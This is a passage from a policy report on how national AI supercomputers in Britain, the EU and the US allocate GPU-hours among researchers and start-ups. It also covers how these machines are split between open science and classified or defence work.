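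Reviewers could cheat by marking down their rivals, so UKRI assigns them proposals from outside their own pool. Because each pool has its own budget of hours, a harsh score does not improve the reviewer's own chances. UKRI (2025) applied the same rule in an earlier call. The rule does not stop reviewers from favouring friends or their own field, although UKRI tries to avoid obvious conflicts of interest when it matches reviewers to proposals.

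Suppose one pool has 2 million GPU-hours. Six top-tier projects ask for 1.4 million in total and receive all of them. Twelve middle-tier projects ask for 100,000 each, but the remaining 600,000 hours are enough for only six, so each of the twelve has an even chance of receiving its hours.

The size of the pools matters when requests vary this much. Eight equal pools would have 1 million GPU-hours each, too few for even one project of the maximum size. Two pools of 4 million could each support two such projects, with 1.2 million hours left for smaller ones.

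The whole budget is modest beside the demand that a national call can attract:

- Isambard-AI's yearly supply: 5,448 × 8,760 = 47.7 million GPU-hours
- The call's share of it: 8 ÷ 47.7 = 17 per cent
- Projects of the maximum size: 8 million ÷ 1.4 million = 5.7
- Projects of the minimum size: 8 million ÷ 50,000 = 160

UKRI therefore had to choose between a handful of large projects and many small ones, and its published rules do not set the balance. A maximum award could cover two training runs the size of the smaller Apertus model's, which took about 600,000 GPU-hours. But all the hours in the call would not be quite enough to repeat the larger model's run, which the Swiss team puts at 8.8 million GPU-hours including interruptions.

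Reviewers score applications on four criteria: fit with the priority areas and credible results; ambition, novelty or an opportunity that only AIRR can provide; past GPU use and a proven need for more; and responsible research. The GPU-use criterion favours groups that already have access to GPUs. Only the responsible research criterion deals directly with possible harm from a project, and the reviewers are fellow applicants, who may have no training in how others could misuse a model.

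Companies, unlike universities, also have to contribute to their project costs. For feasibility studies and industrial research, the donated computing time may make up at most 70 per cent of a small firm's project costs. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the limit is 45 per cent. The limits for medium-sized firms are 60 and 35 per cent.

The effect depends on the value of a GPU-hour. In June 2026 the science ministry of the time, DSIT, offered 160,000 GPU-hours to the best projects from a hackathon. DSIT's *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026) values them at over £500,000, or about £3.13 each. At that price, the minimum award of 50,000 hours is worth £156,000:

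| | Industrial research | Experimental development |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share from computing time, small firm | 70% | 45% |
| Smallest total project cost | £223,000 | £347,000 |
| Firm's own contribution | £67,000 | £191,000 |

Salaries for the project can count towards the contribution, so a firm with several engineers on the work may reach it easily, but a two-person start-up might have trouble.

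The call closed on 17 July and projects could start from 24 August, 38 days later, which is fast for awards of up to 1.4 million GPU-hours. Ten weeks after the deadline, on 28 September, UKRI updated its page on the call without listing the number of applicants or the winners.

### Smaller British awards and the Sovereign AI offer

People who are new to Isambard-AI can start with a smaller award. BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs the machine, lists two year-round application routes on its page *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Gateway offers researchers from any sector up to 10,000 GPU-hours for three months. Rapid Access offers up to 20,000 GPU-hours to small and medium-sized firms developing AI products. The open call starts at 50,000, so a university group that needs 30,000 does not qualify for any of the three.

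The largest awards have grown quickly. UKRI's earlier Innovator route, which closed in January 2026, offered at most 150,000 GPU-hours, about a ninth of the new maximum. UKRI guarded against waste by releasing the full award only to teams that had shown, through a Gateway project or a one-month trial, that their program worked and could use more GPUs.

Start-ups can also seek computing time from Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund of up to £500 million that offers up to 1 million GPU-hours per company. The fund's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria: strategic relevance to the UK, a path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for computing power. The fund's staff therefore choose companies as well as experiments. For any one proposal, small and medium-sized firms may use either this route or the open call, but not both.

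The first six companies given computing time work on subjects from biology to coding assistants. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes their access as fully funded, but Computer Weekly reports that several gave the Sovereign AI fund a negotiated right of first refusal in return, which gives it first claim on a future investment.

Demand far exceeded supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months, an average of about 335,000 each. Isambard-AI would need 17 months to supply that much, even if nobody else used it.

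The fund announced that it would double the hours on offer but gave no total, which can be roughly estimated from the offer's value. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* values the original offer at around £20 million a year. At £3.13 per GPU-hour, this is 6.4 million hours, and doubling it gives 12.8 million, or 27 per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly supply. If this estimate is about right, start-ups chosen by the fund now get more hours than everyone in the open call combined, but only a fifth of what the first 200 applicants requested.

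Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* reports that the planned Fundamental AI Research Lab will receive AIRR time worth tens of millions of pounds over six years. Each such commitment leaves fewer hours for open competition.

### Europe's fast tracks for AI

The European Union allocates computing time through separate tracks for AI companies, AI in science and traditional simulation. These tracks cover the EU's share of each machine, and the host country allocates the rest. The table combines EuroHPC JU's published terms with the approval times for companies from *The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025).

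| Track | Size | Longest award | How projects are chosen | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | small | 3 months | first come, first served | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | first come, first served | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | over 50,000 GPU-hours | 12 months | expert panel | 10 working days |
| AI for Science | fixed amount | 12 months | peer review | about 1 month |
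| Regular (simulation) | large | 12 months | peer review | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale (simulation) | very large | 12 months | peer review | 6 months |

Playground is for companies that want to try a supercomputer for the first time. Staff check eligibility and technical fit but do not compare applicants with each other, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). Fast Lane is for applicants with more experience. Its maximum award would run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months, which is enough to adapt an existing model but not to train a large one.

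Large Scale has two application deadlines a month, so a company may wait up to two weeks before the ten working days begin. This is still much faster than the British open call. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, time on all the tracks is free and users must submit a report when they finish.

The EU also limits how much AI can take. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) caps the industry tracks at 30 per cent of the EU's share of computing time and AI for Science at 25 per cent. If the EU paid for half of a machine with 24,000 accelerators, about the size of JUPITER, the yearly figures would be:

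- All GPU-hours: 24,000 × 8,760 = 210 million
- EU share: 105 million
- Limit for industry: 32 million, or 15 per cent of the machine
- Limit for AI for Science: 26 million, or 12.5 per cent

Even this capped industry share of one machine equals two thirds of Isambard-AI's total capacity. The caps protect simulation users, who would otherwise compete with applicants who get approved much faster.

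Some applicants skip the evaluation because experts have already judged their projects. Companies that won certain awards from the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for new technology, get priority on the industry tracks, and EU-funded research projects get priority in AI for Science. But the experts judged these projects for cash grants, and a strong research plan does not guarantee that a team can run a program on hundreds of GPUs.

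Projects can also receive very large awards outside the normal tracks. In December 2025 OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, became the first AI project to receive "strategic access" to several EU machines at once. OpenEuroLLM (2025) puts the award at more than 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers, which is more than the whole British open call offered.

### From open competition to Genesis in the United States

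DOE's best-known competition, INCITE, has traditionally awarded about 60 per cent of the time on the department's largest open machines. Researchers can apply whether or not DOE funds their work. Outside scientists judge the merit of each proposal, and staff at the computing centres judge whether the program can use most of the machine. A smaller competition, ALCC, favours projects close to DOE's own mission, and the centres' directors give out the remaining hours. This allocation system was designed around simulation, and it rewards teams that have spent years adapting their programs.

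The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), by contrast, is meant to widen the range of people who do AI research (NAIRR Task Force, 2023). Congress set up the task force in 2020 to plan the resource, and the task force expected it to support science, AI safety, and the auditing and testing of AI systems. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024 that combines government machines with computing time and services donated by companies. A programme that aims to widen participation has to give many modest awards, including to colleges with no large computer of their own, even if a few leading laboratories could produce more papers with the same hours.

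The Genesis Mission selects projects by national priority. Teams from laboratories, universities and companies propose work on challenges that DOE has chosen, such as fusion, nuclear power and new materials. According to MeriTalk, Darío Gil said in November 2026 that the programme had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, which means that fewer than 6 per cent of proposals succeeded.

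Gil also said that scientists should be limited only by their imagination, not by a shortage of computing power. Genesis's share of Lux falls short of that goal. Genesis receives half of the machine, or 14 million GPU-hours a year. An equal split among 297 projects would give each about 47,000, slightly less than the smallest award in the British open call. Genesis teams can also use other laboratory machines and commercial clouds, so their total supply is larger.

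NAIRR mainly asks companies to donate resources, whereas applicants in the Genesis grant round that Lockwood criticised effectively needed a company's binding commitment before they could compete. That requirement brings in money and equipment, but it favours researchers with industrial contacts and subjects that already interest companies. A mathematician or a group that tests commercial models for dangerous behaviour may find it harder to attract a partner.

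### Who gets the time

Isambard-AI had few users at first, but the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in the first year. The centre's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, said use had exceeded expectations. Project counts are a weak measure of use, however, because a thousand projects that each used a full Gateway award would need only 10 million GPU-hours, about a fifth of what the machine can supply in a year.

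The consultancy London Economics evaluated AIRR's early operation for the government. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. Around two fifths of users surveyed said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. These answers come only from people who received computing time, not from rejected applicants, who could have shown what happens without it.

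London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity in the period it studied, but saw early signs that demand was reaching the system's limits, particularly because of the hours promised through Sovereign AI. Researchers who had little trouble getting time in 2025 may therefore face much stronger competition now, though the rules for them have hardly changed.

In a companion study, the consultancy Technopolis expects the use of AI computing to grow from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and estimates that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of current British demand for advanced computing. These figures are hard to reconcile if both describe British demand in hours. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, roughly 100 times the yearly supply of Isambard-AI. The percentage may reflect survey answers rather than hours, and Technopolis acknowledges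 that the survey probably overrepresented current users of national facilities.

The study's findings on academic fields are more useful for allocation. Technopolis searched five years of publications and found that references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 per cent. It concludes that future demand will be spread across many disciplines. The six priority areas in the British open call, however, are drawn almost entirely from science and medicine. A historian who wants to train a model on old newspapers could apply for a Gateway award, but would have to present a larger project as "AI for scientific discovery".

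Success rates are available for only a few competitions. In 2024 an EU challenge for AI start-ups received 94 proposals and chose four winners, a rate of 4 per cent. The winners shared 8 million GPU-hours on two machines, according to AndroGuider's *Unbabel Among First AI Startups to Win Millions of GPU Training Hours* (2024), and a fifth company received 800,000 hours on another. The winners had to publish their findings or release their models for non-commercial use. Giving a few companies enough time to train a large model naturally leads to a low success rate. The same 8 million hours could have provided 160 Fast Lane awards of 50,000 hours, more than enough for all 94 applicants, but none of them could have trained a large model.

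Data on unused time are even scarcer. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) reports that 2,334 projects have received 145 million node-hours since December 2021, an average of about 62,000 each. The machines in operation have 23,466 nodes, enough for 206 million node-hours a year, so four years of awards add up to less than one year of present capacity. Some machines opened only recently and host countries allocate their own share, so this does not prove that the machines stood idle. The total also counts hours awarded rather than hours used, and a project may use only half of its award.

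Simulation users have also gained from the new money, but less than AI users. In Britain, UKRI is spending £76 million on four additional national systems. Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* lists two with GPUs, at Birmingham and Cambridge, and two with ordinary processors for traditional simulation, at Edinburgh and University College London. The two simulation systems receive £19.5 million each, according to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*. Their combined £39 million is about an eighth of the £300 million that Isambard-AI was to cost over its life.

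European simulation groups wait longer for computing time than AI start-ups do. Their main tracks have two deadlines a year, so a team that just misses one may wait six months for the next and another four for the review. An AI start-up can get a decision on a large award within a month. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a climate project can plan a year ahead more easily than a young company can. But much of it is administrative, and EuroHPC JU could speed up the simulation tracks without giving them more hours.

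### Do start-ups get what they need?

Interface, a European technology policy think tank, published two studies of whether the AI Factories suit young companies. Lemke and Schneider analysed the hardware, partners and locations of the first 13 factories. Research institutions dominated most of the partnerships. Only slightly more than half included a private company or an organisation that supports companies, and only three offered access to networks of investors or other funders. Nine of the 13 aimed to serve at least five industries, often with little regard for what local firms did.

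They conclude that the factories will serve research well but will probably be of limited value to business, apart from uses such as testing prototypes and adapting existing models. Even a four-day approval is slower than a commercial cloud, where a company can pay for more GPUs and get them immediately. They base this judgement on how the factories are set up, because most had yet to open their new machines and there was little use to study.

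Interface's later study, *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), draws on ten interviews in Poland, with five start-ups, one AI Factory host and four business associations or research bodies. Three of the start-ups work in health, one in space and one in defence. The table shows how many of the ten interviewees raised each point.

| Point raised | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Storing data in Europe | 10 |
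| Cost of computing | 7 |
| Protection of data and intellectual property | 6 |
| Lack of usable data | 6 |
| Bureaucracy and delay | 5 |
| Local human support | 5 |
| Easy switching to commercial clouds | 4 |

All five start-ups named cost as an important constraint, so free computing time is attractive to them. One wanted a decision within two to four weeks, which EuroHPC JU promises on its tracks. Four of the five wanted the machines mainly for training models, and none described large language models as its core work. These companies would gain little from a policy that reserved most of the hours for a national rival to ChatGPT.

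The sample is very small, and neither Polish factory was running at the time of the interviews, so the companies were describing what they expected to need. Still, several of their concerns have little to do with GPU supply. A start-up may turn down free hours if it fears for its data, or if it would have to rewrite its software when it later moves to a commercial cloud.

State-aid law, the EU rules that stop governments from giving selected companies an unfair advantage, also complicates free access. Marek Kasztelnik, who coordinates the GAIA AI Factory in Kraków, told Interface that an exemption covers the half of each factory that EuroHPC JU pays for. Poland had not yet settled how companies could receive free time on the national half. Until it does, start-ups there can rely only on the industry tracks, which have at most 15 per cent of a machine that the EU half-funds.

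Kasztelnik described the factories as an alternative to venture capital because they support young companies without taking a stake in them. Britain's Sovereign AI takes a middle course, giving companies free computing time but, in some cases, securing first claim on a future investment. That claim may eventually earn the public some money, but it also gives the fund an interest in a company's success while the fund decides whether rival start-ups get computing time.

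### How poor allocation shows in published data

When very few proposals succeed, most of the work of applying is wasted. If each of the 5,000 Genesis proposals took one person two weeks, together they took about 200 working years, 94 per cent of it spent on proposals that failed. A short first-stage application would save much of this work.

Requests that cluster at a limit are another sign. If half the applicants to the British call asked for exactly the minimum of 50,000 GPU-hours, many probably needed less and inflated their plans to qualify. A cluster at the maximum of 1.4 million would suggest that the maximum is too low, or that applicants have no reason to ask for less. Centres can test this by comparing each request with the hours the project used.

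They can also monitor use during the project. A team that starts in January with 600,000 GPU-hours for the year should have used roughly half by the end of June. If it has used only 50,000, staff can help with the program or give some of the hours to someone else. Without such checks, teams often rush to use up their hours in the last weeks, when the queue is longest. The quotas in the British open call are meant to spread use more evenly over each project's life.

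Averages can hide favouritism. London Economics' figures work out at nearly ten projects per university, but the average would be the same if one university had 200 projects and most of the others had five. Publishing hours by institution, field and type of organisation would show how evenly they are shared. The figures should include awards made without competition, such as strategic access and priority passes, because a programme could run a fair competition for a tenth of its hours and award the rest by invitation.

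It is harder to find out whether the chosen projects were better than the rejected ones. Successful applicants usually have more money, staff and experience, so they would probably have done better even without the hours. Britain's partial lottery chooses at random among middle-tier projects in the same pool, so UKRI could avoid this problem by following both winners and losers for a few years and comparing their papers, products and later funding. One call may include too few projects for a clear answer, but several calls under the same rules would give the first good estimate of what a free GPU-hour achieves.

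## Separating open science from security work

Governments also want their supercomputers for work that cannot be published. Nuclear-weapons laboratories and armed forces use the same accelerators as university scientists and increasingly want the same AI models. A centre that serves both groups has to decide who may log in, which data may go on the machine, and whose jobs stop when both need it at once.

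Security rules come in degrees. Export-controlled data are unclassified, but the law limits which foreigners may see them, and data on military equipment fall under stricter export rules than most. Classified data may go only to people with a security clearance, on networks cut off from the internet. Stricter rules make a machine harder to share. Governments use four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | Main cost to open science |
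|---|---|---|
| Move the machine to a classified network after an open period | Venado, Los Alamos | every later hour |
| Build twin machines | Mission and Vision, Los Alamos | the open twin may come later or be smaller |
| Protect part of a shared machine | Lux, Oak Ridge | nodes set aside, stricter rules for some projects |
| Keep a right to interrupt open work | Isambard-AI, Bristol | delays of unknown length |

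### Venado: one open year

Venado opened in April 2024 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, one of the three laboratories that look after US nuclear weapons. It has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips, the same type as Isambard-AI and Alps. Running continuously, they could supply 22 million GPU-hours a year, just under half of Isambard-AI's total.

For about a year, scientists used Venado for unclassified research on materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) describes a project led by Danny Perez on the forces between atoms. Quantum calculations of these forces are accurate but slow, so for 20 years researchers had to choose between simulating a few atoms accurately for a very short time and simulating many atoms less accurately. A machine-learning model trained on quantum results can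 avoid this trade-off, but it can also fail badly when atoms are in positions unlike any in its training data.

Perez's team wrote software that finds such gaps and fills them with new quantum calculations, without human help. Venado ran tens of thousands of these calculations a day, so the team could produce a model within 24 hours instead of several weeks. One application is choosing materials for the walls of fusion reactors. The team is also working with a German research centre, the Interdisciplinary Centre for Advanced Materials Simulation, on a single model that would cover any material.

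A second team trained a model with 3 billion weights to predict how materials break under stress. Most earlier models of this kind had fewer than a million weights, and researchers had to retrain them for each material. The new model covers steel, aluminium, tungsten, shale and PBX, a type of explosive. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists safer bridges and earthquake-proof buildings among the uses of such research, along with weapons design. So even in Venado's open year, some of its unclassified work was close to the laboratory's weapons mission.

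The open period ended soon afterwards. In January 2025 Los Alamos announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network, where it would serve all three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). By late August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model, and its new uses included studying how plutonium ages and working on safeguards against biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The model has to run inside the classified network because scientists cannot enter classified data into a public chatbot.

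Mark Chadwick, who leads the laboratory's simulation and computing work, said in May 2025 that the laboratory had always intended to move Venado, and that the move "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast. HPE, which built the machine, described it in a press release as "initially designated as a system for unclassified research". The two accounts are compatible if the laboratory planned a limited open period from the start. But Chadwick was speaking three months after the laboratory announced the move, so his statement does not show what open-science users knew in 2024, when they were deciding which projects to build around Venado.

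The date for a replacement has slipped. In August 2025 the laboratory planned to install another AI machine, for basic science, in 2026. Two months later it announced Vision, an unclassified successor to Venado, for 2027. In July 2026 it said that Mission, Vision's classified counterpart, and Vision would be fully deployed in "2027 and 2028". It did not specify which year applied to which machine, but the order suggests 2028 for Vision.

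If open users wait three years, they lose access to about 67 million GPU-hours. They can still use Chicoma, a Los Alamos supercomputer for open science. The fracture team ran most of its physics simulations on Chicoma, but it needed Venado to train its model.

Moving a machine from open to classified work means the government pays for only one, scientists get early use of new hardware, and security users receive a system already tested by a year of open work. But the move is hard to reverse, because staff would have to clear or replace every part that might still hold classified data. If Venado lasts five years, about four fifths of its GPU-hours will go to classified work. A centre that chooses this arrangement should publish the date open access will end before the machine opens, and secure funding for a replacement by that date.

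### Mission and Vision: twin machines

Los Alamos will use separate machines for classified and unclassified work in its next generation of supercomputers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) describes Mission as a system for classified work only, which will replace Crossroads, its current machine for weapons simulation. Vision will be available for unclassified work in materials science, nuclear science, energy and biomedicine. HPE will build both with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the two machines should have similar AI capabilities.

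Twin machines benefit both open science and security work. Scientists can develop a program on the open machine, with help from outside experts, and then copy it to the classified one, where it should run with few changes. Nobody has to clear classified data from Vision between jobs. Open users are also protected from sudden demand, because security staff who need more computing time will try to get it on Mission first.

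It costs more, and the open twin is the easier one to postpone. NNSA (2026), the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs DOE's nuclear-weapons programme, gives the same two years for full deployment. The first part of Mission, called Starlight, was due before either full system, in late 2026. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) says that Starlight fills two racks and that each Rubin GPU should have over 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's. If each rack holds 72 GPUs, as the product's name implies, the calculation is:

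- GPUs in Starlight: 2 × 72 = 144
- Equivalent in Venado's GPUs: 144 × 12 = 1,728
- Compared with Venado: 1,728 ÷ 2,560 = about two thirds

So classified work could gain computing capacity equal to two thirds of Venado before open users get their replacement machine. The factor of 12 probably comes from comparing FP4 on the new chip with FP8 on the old one, so the gain in training would be smaller.

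By the same factor, Vision would need 213 Rubin GPUs to match Venado. It is unclear whether Vision will be much larger than that. Nvidia did not disclose the machines' expected performance when it presented them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory*. Both machines also depend on funding that Congress had not yet approved when the laboratory announced them.

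An unclassified machine is not necessarily open to outside researchers. Vision will support Los Alamos's own research programme, which includes national-security projects, so a university group cannot assume that it may apply for time as it would at Oak Ridge. A third machine, Veritas, will arrive alongside the twins and serve the same internal programme. Los Alamos may therefore have plenty of unclassified computing but offer little of it to outsiders.

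### Lux: security levels on a shared machine

Oak Ridge lets sensitive but unclassified projects share Lux with open ones. OLCF runs the machine under rules called DOE Moderate, which also apply to Frontier. US government standards grade systems as low, moderate or high according to the harm a breach would cause. The Moderate rules allow export-controlled programs and data, so a company could simulate a controlled industrial process on Lux while a university group trains an open model on other nodes.

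OLCF plans to add a stricter level, Moderate-Enhanced, for patients' health records and for technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military equipment and know-how. A defence contractor could then use Lux to help design a missile part. Neither level permits classified work.

On a shared machine, a centre typically gives a protected project its own storage area and user group, and clears the memory of each node before the next job starts. It may also reserve some nodes for protected work. The reservation costs open users little if the nodes are busy and rather more if they are not. Suppose OLCF reserved 50 of Lux's roughly 504 nodes:

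- Share of the machine: 50 ÷ 504 = 10 per cent
- Node-hours a year: 3.5 million × 10 per cent = 350,000
- Node-hours lost if the nodes stood idle half the time: 175,000

The idle time alone would equal the smallest block that a partner can buy on Lux. OLCF could avoid much of this loss by lending empty nodes to open projects and clearing them before they return to protected work.

In normal times, this arrangement preserves more open science than the other three. Foreign researchers can keep using the rest of the machine, and health researchers benefit from the same controls as weapons engineers. But restricted work can grow without any announcement. Lux's published split between Genesis and paying partners shows who provides the money or sets the priorities, but not how much of either half goes to export-controlled projects.

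### Britain's right to interrupt

Britain's AIRR machines include no separate classified counterpart to Isambard-AI. Britain relies instead on a clause in the terms of the 2026 open call that lets UKRI and the science ministry pause a project's access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". Both bodies promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling.

The clause doesn't disrupt research until someone uses it. An emergency project could have thousands of GPUs within hours, and scientists would have the machine for the rest of the year. AI training jobs also tolerate a pause fairly well if they have time to save a checkpoint first.

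The main drawback is delay. A project with the largest award, 1.4 million GPU-hours over 12 months, must keep about 160 GPUs busy all year. If the government paused it for four weeks at the halfway point, the project would have 22 weeks to use its remaining 700,000 GPU-hours and would need about 190 GPUs at a time, nearly a fifth more. UKRI would therefore have to relax the project's usage quota or extend the project. If the government took the whole machine for those four weeks, it would use 3.7 million GPU-hours, almost half of what the call offered for the year.

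The wording leaves UKRI a lot of freedom. "High priority" could describe a favoured company's training run as easily as a military emergency, and the call sets no limit on the length or number of pauses. Scientists would find the right to pause work easier to accept if it came with a maximum number of days a year, the automatic return of lost hours, and a public notice after each pause.

Defence research can also gain access through the standard application process. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* of June 2025 named "AI for defence and national security" as one of its four priority areas, alongside fundamental AI research, biosciences and materials discovery. Applicants described their projects in an ordinary online form, so the call was clearly not meant for classified work. It did not reserve compute hours for any of the four areas. The much larger 2026 call does not list defence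 among its six priority areas, although a materials or quantum project can still have military uses.

### Defence money enters Genesis

The Genesis Mission began at DOE, which has always combined open science with nuclear weapons work, and became a government-wide programme in July 2026. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Department of Defense was on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. If both sums count towards the $5 billion that federal agencies have promised, about 30 per cent of the money would come from the military.

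Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, justified the spending mainly by arguing that outsourcing had weakened America's defence industrial base and wider supply chains. He said that new methods would work better than rebuilding the old ones. He was particularly interested in quantum technology and digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real objects such as engines or factories.

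The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes 18 of the programme's research challenges. Eight of them involve the defence department or NNSA, but their aims vary widely:

- Three concern nuclear weapons or nuclear materials. In one of these, the defence department and NNSA will use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. The others cover new materials for the nuclear-weapons complex and ways of tracing nuclear material or the debris of an explosion to its source.
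- One concerns the early detection of biological threats.
- Four have large civilian uses: finding new uses for existing drugs, industrial biology, quantum computing and sensing, and predicting how living systems behave.

All the agencies will use the platform that DOE has built. GovConWire reports that universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, which DOE chose in July, while national laboratories lead 87 and companies 19. This is good evidence that Genesis still serves open science, although one weapons project could use more GPU-hours than 50 university teams.

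A small share of the military's money would be enough to change the balance on a single machine. At $2 per GPU-hour, 2 per cent of $1.3 billion would buy 13 million GPU-hours, nearly as many as Genesis receives on Lux in a year. Everyone may gain if the department spends the money on extra machines, but university teams will wait longer if it pays for research that competes for existing hours.

### What EU law allows

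Europe's public supercomputers are mainly civilian, but the law does not limit them to civilian work. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), their use "shall focus on civilian applications". The preamble includes cybersecurity work with both civilian and military uses in that focus. Users who receive free computing time must share what they learn under open-science rules, except for small and medium-sized firms working on private innovation.

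The same regulation makes an exception for projects that the EU considers essential for its security and defence. If the EU asks, EuroHPC's executive director must give them direct access. Health, climate and other emergencies qualify in the same way. These projects do not have to compete for time. The regulation limits commercial services to 20 per cent of the EU's share of each machine, but it sets no limit on hours for these projects.

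The law on Gigafactories now provides more explicitly for security users. The Commission's July 2025 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)414* (2025), provided for special access rules only for "strategic" projects. The final version, which the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026, adds separate rules for projects "related to security". EuroHPC's governing board will write these rules. The new article on Gigafactories does not repeat the 2021 sentence about civilian applications.

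A related change in EU funding law is more explicit about defence. The European Parliament's *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025) states in its preamble that Gigafactories should become "key infrastructure" for expanding AI in defence technologies. A preamble explains a law's purpose but does not itself create rights or duties. The binding part lets the EU exclude foreign-controlled organisations from funding calls for technology with both civilian and military uses, and from the computing capacity built under those calls. The EU may do so only for duly justified security reasons and where strictly necessary.

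A European laboratory with an American or Asian parent company could therefore lose access to some capacity even if its project is entirely civilian. The effect will depend on how many calls carry the dual-use label, which could protect just a few sensitive systems or make foreign ownership an obstacle across much of Europe's AI infrastructure.

### Does sharing help or harm science?

Security users have a reasonable claim to modern machines. Nuclear-weapons laboratories rely on simulation because the United States no longer conducts explosive nuclear tests, and AI can speed up that work as it does open materials research. If these users cannot share a public machine, the government will have to buy them a separate one or pay for secure commercial clouds, and open-science researchers will get no computing time on either.

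Their budgets can also pay for machines that scientists use. NNSA is developing Vision, an unclassified computer, together with a classified one, and much of the engineering serves both. Los Alamos worked with Nvidia for years on processors that move data to and from memory faster. Slow data movement also limits many open simulations, and Nvidia sells the resulting chips to other customers. Some security work, such as the early detection of a dangerous disease, benefits the public directly.

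Losing access harms scientists in ways that a count of GPU-hours does not measure. When a machine moves to a classified network, foreign partners can no longer log in, and neither can most domestic university researchers, because they lack clearance. Perez's collaboration with the German centre can continue only on other machines. Doctoral students are also affected, because they need results they can publish for their theses.

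Reproducing earlier work also becomes harder. Other groups can check an open result if they have the program, the data and a comparable machine. Once the data or the trained model is behind a security barrier, they must take the result on trust. This is especially a problem for AI models, which can fail in ways their developers did not test for. It also hurts the weapons laboratories, because outside scientists can no longer find mistakes in methods that the laboratories now use for classified work.

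A classified machine is also harder to oversee from outside. Los Alamos, NNSA and members of Congress with the right clearance can find out what runs on Venado, but independent researchers cannot. OpenAI presumably sees little of how the laboratories use its model. If governments move more of their largest AI machines onto closed networks, public centres will become less useful for testing oversight methods in the open.

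The strength of these objections depends on the arrangement. Sharing a machine between security levels, or giving security work a limited right to interrupt, takes few hours from science, and both suit countries with only one large AI machine. Twin machines, one open and one classified, are better for frequent classified work, provided that the open one arrives no later than the other. Moving an open machine to classified work, as happened with Venado, is hard to justify unless a replacement is already on order, because open users lose years of computing time to the security programme.

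### Measuring a shift towards restricted use

A government could turn a scientific machine into a mainly military one without changing its name or its published purpose. GPU-hours by type of use would reveal this most directly. The announcements and rules discussed above contain only part of the necessary information:

| Measure | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Size of open and closed machines | speed of each chip in Mission and Vision | number of chips in each machine |
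| Opening dates | 2027 and 2028 for the pair | a separate date for Vision |
| Restricted work on Lux | split between Genesis and paying partners | hours for export-controlled projects |
| Interruptions on Isambard-AI | the right to pause projects | number and length of pauses, hours returned |
| Defence money in Genesis | amounts for two years | how much buys computing time, and for whom |
| EU security and defence access | the legal rule | number of requests, hours granted |

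Europe already collects some of the missing numbers. Every site that hosts a EuroHPC supercomputer must produce the same yearly audit report as the Gigafactories. The board must also monitor the EU's hours by country and category of user, but the regulation does not require it to publish the results. A journalist or researcher can request the results because EU rules on public access to documents apply to EuroHPC, but those rules allow refusals to protect defence and public security.

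Governments have good reasons to keep individual classified projects secret, but a yearly total of the computing time those projects use reveals much less. If Los Alamos reported that 80 per cent of its GPU-hours went to classified work, a foreign government would learn little about any weapon. Monthly figures would be riskier because a sudden jump could point to an urgent project.

The totals need to include hours as well as percentages. Suppose a centre supplies 20 million open GPU-hours a year and then adds a classified machine with 60 million. The open share falls from 100 to 25 per cent, although scientists have lost nothing. If the centre instead builds an open machine half the size of its existing one and then moves the existing one to a classified network, the open share is one third, higher than in the first case, but scientists have lost 10 million hours a year.

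Outsiders can use published papers to check how open a machine is. They can search acknowledgements for its name, as Bianchini and colleagues did for supercomputers in general, and calculate the share of papers with foreign co-authors. A fall in that share might be the first sign of tighter access rules on a machine that is still officially open. The total number of papers changes more slowly, because scientists may keep publishing results from Venado's open year long after losing access to the machine.

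## Checking who uses large amounts of compute and for what

A centre knows almost to the minute how many GPU-hours each project has used, but it has to convert them into FLOP to compare them with the legal thresholds for AI training. Even an exact total would not show what the project is for, so the centre also has to check people and proposals.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

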